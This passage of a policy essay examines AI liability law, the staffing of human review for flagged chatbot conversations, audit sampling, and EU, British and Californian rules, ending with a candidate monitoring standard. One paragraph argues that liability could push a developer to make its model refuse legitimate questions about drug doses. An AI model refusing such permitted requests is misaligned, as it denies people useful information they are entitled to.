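Van der Merwe and colleagues argued in Lawfare that tort law should play a supporting role to regulation. In a reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that strict liability would be easier to apply than negligence because courts wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. A jury wouldn't have to decide, for example, how many reviewers a company should have had. Strict liability would also give companies a reason to look for new precautions, whereas negligence, on Weil's account, requires only well-established ones.

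In the earlier example, strict liability makes the company pay for all the harm. Not looking would cost it $40 million, and looking and repairing would cost $25 million, so it would look.

Ramakrishnan calls this only a partial cure, because victims must still prove that the AI system caused their injuries, and a company's own investigation may produce that proof. Suppose victims can prove causation in 30 percent of cases if the company never looked and in 90 percent if it did. Not looking would then cost the company $12 million, while looking and repairing would cost $24 million. Evidence that the company knew about the danger could still lead to punitive damages.

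Ramakrishnan's larger objection, that much of the benefit of AI goes to others, also applies to individual answers. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used information about drug doses to hurt himself, it would probably make the model refuse questions about doses, although many people ask for good reasons. Liability could also make monitoring excessive. The developer would pay for every threat it missed but not for most of the innocent users it banned or reported, so it would have a reason to act on weak suspicions.

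Weil replies that governments can subsidize useful AI instead of letting developers impose the costs on victims. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy doesn't change the developer's incentive when it decides how the model should answer a particular question. A subsidy for each useful answer might change that incentive, but it would be very hard to administer.

A narrower form of strict liability, for products that malfunction, could discourage safety measures. Under one American definition, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker evidently intended. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) points out that a developer intends a safety filter to stop all harmful content, so every miss counts as a malfunction, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". A company that never installed a filter would avoid this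 liability, though it might be negligent.

Another difficulty is that a company can't pay for harms that exceed its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care.

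Weil's solution is to punish near misses. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss was $2 billion. Weil would let each victim collect $20 million in punitive damages, which adds up to that amount. He admits that courts rarely allow punitive damages at such a high multiple of the actual harm. The prospect of paying $2 billion would also give a company a strong reason not to investigate a near miss that outsiders hadn't noticed.

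Other proposals limit strict liability to certain harms. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that covers only catastrophes, so it probably wouldn't affect most suits over chatbots. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* would make companies pay for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI systems. A court applying that rule to Tumbler Ridge might not have to consider OpenAI's staffing, but it would have to decide whether the shooting arose from the use of ChatGPT. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) recommends different rules for different uses and harms, including negligence for some.

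### Can small companies afford it?

A monitoring duty could favor the largest developers because some of its costs hardly depend on the number of users. If a monitoring system costs $10 million a year, a company with 1.2 billion users pays less than one cent per user, while a company with a million users pays $10 per user. The Hand formula accounts for this difference by requiring less of a small service, but a statute that required the same system of every developer would ignore it.

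Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has warned that differing state rules on liability would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) responds in *The Case for AI Liability* that strict liability has no compliance requirements that could differ from state to state, because a company pays for the harm it causes. But a small company may be unable to pay for a large harm, which weakens its incentive to prevent one. In his 2024 article, Weil proposes compulsory insurance for potentially dangerous systems. A small developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough money to insure itself, could not then release its model.

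## What ratio of monitoring to deployment could be defended?

To stay within the law, a company of any size would need to know how much monitoring is enough for the number of people it serves. A reviewer's workload depends on the number of flags and how long each one takes. The number of reviewers per million users is a poor guide to whether staffing is adequate, because most chatbot users never write anything that a reviewer needs to read. California's limit on patients per nurse is a similar ratio, but it suits hospitals better because every patient on a ward needs a nurse.

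### How many reviewers one company needs

Suppose a chatbot company has 100 million weekly users and its software flags 0.1 percent of them once each, which makes 100,000 flags a week. Each flag takes 10 minutes to read. A reviewer who reads for 30 hours a week, and spends the rest of the time on training, breaks and meetings, can read 180 flags. The company needs about 556 reviewers to read them all.

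If a new feature raised the number of flags by 10 percent for a week, that team would leave almost 10,000 unread and have no spare hours to catch up. If the company plans for a normal week to take up 80 percent of its reviewers' time, it needs 695 reviewers, who can read about 125,000 flags in a busy week.

The next table changes the assumptions but keeps the 100 million users. Each team is just large enough to read every flag.

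| Flag rate | Minutes per flag | Reviewers needed | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 556 | 5.6 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 56 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 1,667 | 16.7 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 112 | 1.1 |

The largest team is about 30 times the size of the smallest, yet none has a backlog. The first company's ratio is almost the same as Facebook's for Burmese in November 2018, when Facebook was still struggling to find hate speech in that language. A company can also raise its ratio without monitoring any better, for example by counting people who only deal with spam.

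### What a small team can do

Now suppose the company has only 100 reviewers. They read 18,000 of the 100,000 flags raised each week, so 82,000 go unread. After 10 weeks, 820,000 flags are waiting, and if the team reads them in order, a new flag will wait about 46 weeks. To keep up, the company can hire more reviewers, flag less, or serve fewer people.

Hiring 595 reviewers at $100,000 each would cost $59.5 million a year, or about 60 cents per user. Employees would also read 4.3 million more private conversations a year. The backlog would keep growing during the months it takes to recruit and train the reviewers.

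Flagging less costs almost no money. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 weekly flags involve serious danger, and 900 of those are among the 18,000 that the software scores highest. If the company raises its threshold so that it flags only these 18,000, its reviewers can read every flag, but they miss the other 100 serious cases each week and have no record of them.

The company could instead keep all 100,000 flags and have its reviewers start with the highest scores. They would read the same 18,000 conversations, so the 100 serious cases would still go unread. But the company could sample the unread flags to find out what it was missing and decide how many people to hire. The unread flags would also be evidence against the company in a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to prefer the higher threshold.

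With 100 reviewers, the company could serve only 18 million people, or 14.4 million with the same slack as before. If it makes $10 a year from each user, turning away 82 million people would cost $820 million a year, almost 14 times as much as hiring. Those people would lose the service, and some of the dangerous ones would use a competitor's. A permanent cap is therefore hard to justify when the company can hire reviewers.

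A temporary stop on new accounts is much cheaper. If the company normally gains two million users a month, a six-month pause would cost it about $30 million, assuming that everyone it turned away joined as soon as the pause ended. The existing users would still raise more flags than 100 reviewers could read, so the pause would only stop the gap from widening while the company hired more reviewers.

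### Better measures

Measuring automated coverage shows which parts of a service have no check, such as voice calls or a newly launched product. A company can game this measure by running a check that almost never raises a flag, as TD Bank did with its limits for Zelle payments. To prevent this, an auditor could plant 1,000 invented threats in test accounts and count how many the software flags. The company might then train its software on the auditor's usual examples, so the auditor would have to keep writing new ones.

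If reviewers read only a small share of flags, the company is short of staff. But the share can rise without more staff if the company flags less or reviewers close flags after a glance, so it means little without the flag threshold and the average time per flag. A second reviewer should also recheck a sample of decisions without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

Reviewers may also defer to the software. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed it toward a blocked exit instead of a clearly marked safe route, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. A reviewer who sees a low risk score next to a threat might similarly dismiss the threat. Htin suggests making judges explain their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score for a defendant, and a chatbot company could likewise hide the score until the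 reviewer has decided.

Review is useful only if it comes before the harm, and the time available varies widely. In Ethiopia, gunmen killed Professor Meareg 20 days after his son's first report to Facebook. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI closed the attacker's account. An AI agent breaking into a computer network may finish in minutes, so only software can stop it. A company therefore needs a separate time limit for reviewing each kind of danger, and should measure the share of flags it reviews within that limit.

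Average waiting times are easy to manipulate. The company with 100 reviewers could have them read the newest flags first. It could then truthfully report that every flag they read had waited less than an hour, even though they never opened 82 percent of the flags. The measure has to count an unread flag as late once its time limit has passed.

Companies should report all these figures by language and product, because an overall average can hide a complete gap. Reviewers who read 95 percent of flags on time may be reading every flag in English and none in the languages that make up the other 5 percent. A company could evade this requirement by leaving a language off its list of supported languages while the model still answers in it.

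Covering many languages can take more reviewers than the number of flags alone would require. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 5.6 people if each is on duty for 30 hours. Doing that in 50 languages would take 280 people, even if some of them had almost nothing to read. Good machine translation would reduce that number considerably.

Products that other companies build on a model are harder for the developer to monitor. Htin accepts that a developer can't monitor countless outside uses, and would make the companies that deploy a model report major failures and near misses to a central database. When a developer reports its monitoring coverage, it should at least state how much of its traffic it leaves to customers to monitor.

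### What a clean audit proves

None of the measures so far would reveal harmful conversations that the software didn't flag. To find those, someone has to read unflagged conversations, and what they find depends heavily on how many they read.

If a share p of all conversations is serious, the chance that n random ones include no serious case is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who reads 3,000 and finds none can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would have produced such a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. The cutoff is the value of p for which

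(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 0.001, or 0.1 percent. (For other large samples, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation.)

In a billion conversations, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean a million serious cases, so a clean audit that puts the rate below 0.1 percent is consistent with no serious cases and also with several hundred thousand. Auditors also miss cases, and if they recognize only 80 percent of the serious ones, the upper limit rises from 0.1 to 0.125 percent.

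To lower the limit to one in a million, auditors would have to read three million conversations without finding a serious case. At two minutes each, that would take 64 people a year, and nearly all the conversations would be innocent. A language model could read them far more cheaply, but it might miss the same cases as the screening software, especially if one company built both.

Auditors can learn more by reading conversations that the software scored just below its threshold. Suppose 10 million of the billion conversations fall in that range. If auditors read 3,000 of them, no more than they read for the random sample, and find 30 serious cases, they can estimate that the range contains about 100,000 serious cases, and probably between 70,000 and 140,000.

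But this sample can't reveal dangers that the software doesn't recognize at all. According to Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI's software gave his last photograph a risk score of zero, so an audit of near misses would have missed it. A company also needs random samples and planted tests. Even then, it could get a flattering result by defining "serious" narrowly, or by drawing several samples and publishing the best one. So an outsider should set the definition and draw the sample.

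### What the law already requires

The main European, British and Californian rules don't set a minimum number of reviewers, a share of flags that companies must read, or a general time limit for reading them. The numbers they do set mostly concern how soon a company must report an incident it already knows about.

Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must monitor them after release according to a written plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats that article as having applied to AI in regulated products since August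 2, 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so it is unclear which companies must comply yet.

The Omnibus also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, so that companies can tailor monitoring to their own organization. This makes a numerical minimum for high-risk systems less likely in the near future.

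A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, but another part of the Omnibus has applied to chatbots since December 2, 2026. Companies may not offer a system in the EU that foreseeably produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists abuse detection as one possible safeguard, and calls for companies to correct misuse they observe or receive reports of. The safeguards must keep up with the state of the art, so what counts as adequate will change as monitoring software improves.

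Developers of the most powerful models have further duties under the AI Act, and can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025). Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. They promise "appropriate" monitoring after release and enough staff, money and computing power for the risks their models pose. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for its purpose, but doesn't specify how large a monitoring team must be.

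The code's deadlines are more precise. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, a death within 10, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15. Each deadline runs from when the company learns its model was involved, so a company that learns of fewer incidents has fewer to report. To counter this, signatories must also look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and social media.

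Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office says it prefers to start with technical discussions. Officials could use them to ask companies for their unpublished numbers of flags and reviewers.

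The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them, to report twice a year how many moderators they have for each language. The rule sets no minimum, so a platform with one Dutch-speaking moderator complies by reporting that number, though officials could still find its wider efforts to reduce risk inadequate.

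Britain's rules come closest to regulating staff levels. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published its *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* in December 2024, and the first codes took effect in March 2025. Under the draft, large or risky services should set targets for how quickly and accurately they moderate content, record their performance, and employ enough people to meet the targets. They should also plan for sudden increases in demand and for the languages their British users speak.

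Under the Ofcom draft, moderators should also check "an appropriate proportion" of the suspected child abuse images that software detects, and the company should record that proportion and keep statistics on how many it checks. A later draft, Ofcom's *Draft consolidated version of U2U code*, extends this approach to intimate images shared without consent. Both drafts let the company choose the proportion, so it could choose a low one. The codes are also a poor fit for private conversations with a chatbot, because they cover content that users share with each other.

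California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 1, 2026. Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The bill sets no minimum for everyday monitoring.

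Senate Bill 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a published procedure for preventing the chatbots from producing suicidal content and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027, they must report every year how often they referred users to crisis services. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. But the law does not require a person to read any conversation.

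Htin complains that laws on human oversight require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. The same is true of most of these rules. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* makes a related criticism, that Ofcom's proposals for detection software describe how a company should evaluate and configure the software but lack concrete requirements.

### A candidate standard

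The standard below combines the better measures with parts of these rules. No court, legislature or company has adopted it, and its numbers are only illustrations.

Software would screen every conversation and sort flags into three tiers.

| Tier | Example | Share that people review | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A plan to kill a particular person tonight | All | One hour |
| Serious | Weeks of conversation that reinforce a delusion | All | Two days |
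| Routine | A small advertising scam | 5%, chosen at random | 30 days |

The serious tier requires software that looks for gradual changes across a user's conversations. Lange recommends this because a threshold designed for sudden emergencies would miss a slow decline. He also wants companies to write down in advance how they will respond to each pattern they find and who is responsible.

Suppose the company with 100,000 weekly flags has 1,000 urgent ones, which take 30 minutes each to review, and 19,000 serious and 80,000 routine ones, which take 10 minutes each. It would need 181 reviewers, including the same slack as before, instead of the 709 needed to read everything. With only 100 reviewers, it could read all the urgent flags but at most 15,000 of the serious ones.

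If the company missed the time limit for more than 5 percent of its urgent and serious flags two weeks in a row, it would have to stop opening new accounts for the affected product or language. It could start again after meeting the limits for two weeks. Existing users would keep their access. The team of 100 would miss the time limit for at least 20 percent of these flags, so the company could not grow until it hired more people or improved its software.

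This rule draws on the US regulator's cap on TD Bank's assets. The EU code's examples of safety measures also include widening access gradually, based on what monitoring finds. But the code doesn't require this or set the backlog size at which a company should stop adding users.

The staff who set the flag threshold should not report to managers responsible for growth. Lange proposes a similar separation between teams that pursue user engagement and teams whose decisions affect users' welfare. The EU code encourages companies to have an executive who oversees risk monitoring and isn't also in charge of research or products.

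Every three months, the company would publish the number of flags in each tier and the share it reviewed on time, broken down by language and product. It would also publish any change to its thresholds and an outside auditor's estimate of how many serious cases the software missed, with the margin of error. It could leave out details that would help users evade detection.

### Objections to the standard

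The time limits are arbitrary. One hour may be too long for one threat and needlessly short for another, and the Hand formula would justify different limits for different companies. Ofcom avoids the problem by letting each company set its own targets, but a careless company can set easy ones. A compromise would be to let a company depart from the standard limits if it published its reasons, which a court could assess.

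A company could also meet the standard by flagging fewer cases. Suppose it raises its threshold and as a result misses 100 serious cases a week among 100 million users. That is one user in a million, so an audit of 3,000 random users would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including one of them. Auditors would have a better chance if they sampled just below the new threshold. But the company designs the scoring software and could change it so that the missed cases scored much lower.

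Even the smaller team might be unaffordable for some dangers. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If each triggered one flag that took 10 minutes to read, OpenAI would need 10,000 reviewers costing $1 billion a year, before counting false alarms. The standard would have to let software respond to most of these users and reserve human review for those who seem to be in immediate danger. It would then depend heavily on how well the software can identify that smaller group.

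The standard measures how quickly staff review flags better than how well they judge them. OpenAI's staff did read the flag on the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and the dispute is about what they decided. A company with the same threshold for calling the police could meet every time limit and make the same decision. Htin warns that human overseers often take the blame for a badly designed system, as the safety driver did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. A company might likewise show that its staff reviewed flags on time, then blame one of them for an error that its own rules made likely.

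Stopping new accounts would hurt people who had done nothing wrong, and might send them to a service with less monitoring or to a model they can run privately. Pranksters or a competitor could also sabotage the company by creating thousands of accounts and typing fake threats until the backlog triggered a pause. The company would need permission to exclude such accounts from its figures, but it could abuse that permission by labeling real threats as fake.

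Small companies would struggle to meet the one-hour limit, since keeping even one reviewer on duty around the clock takes about six people. They could share a review service or delay companion features until they could afford their own reviewers. Either option might make them more dependent on the largest developers, which already have the staff.

Nobody has shown that a standard like this would prevent injuries. Reading a flag within an hour helps only if the reviewer recognizes the danger and can act on it. A regulator could find out more by introducing the time limits for some products before others and comparing what happened to users whose conversations raised similar flags. But the deaths and attacks that matter most are rare, and a company often doesn't learn what happened to a user after a conversation.
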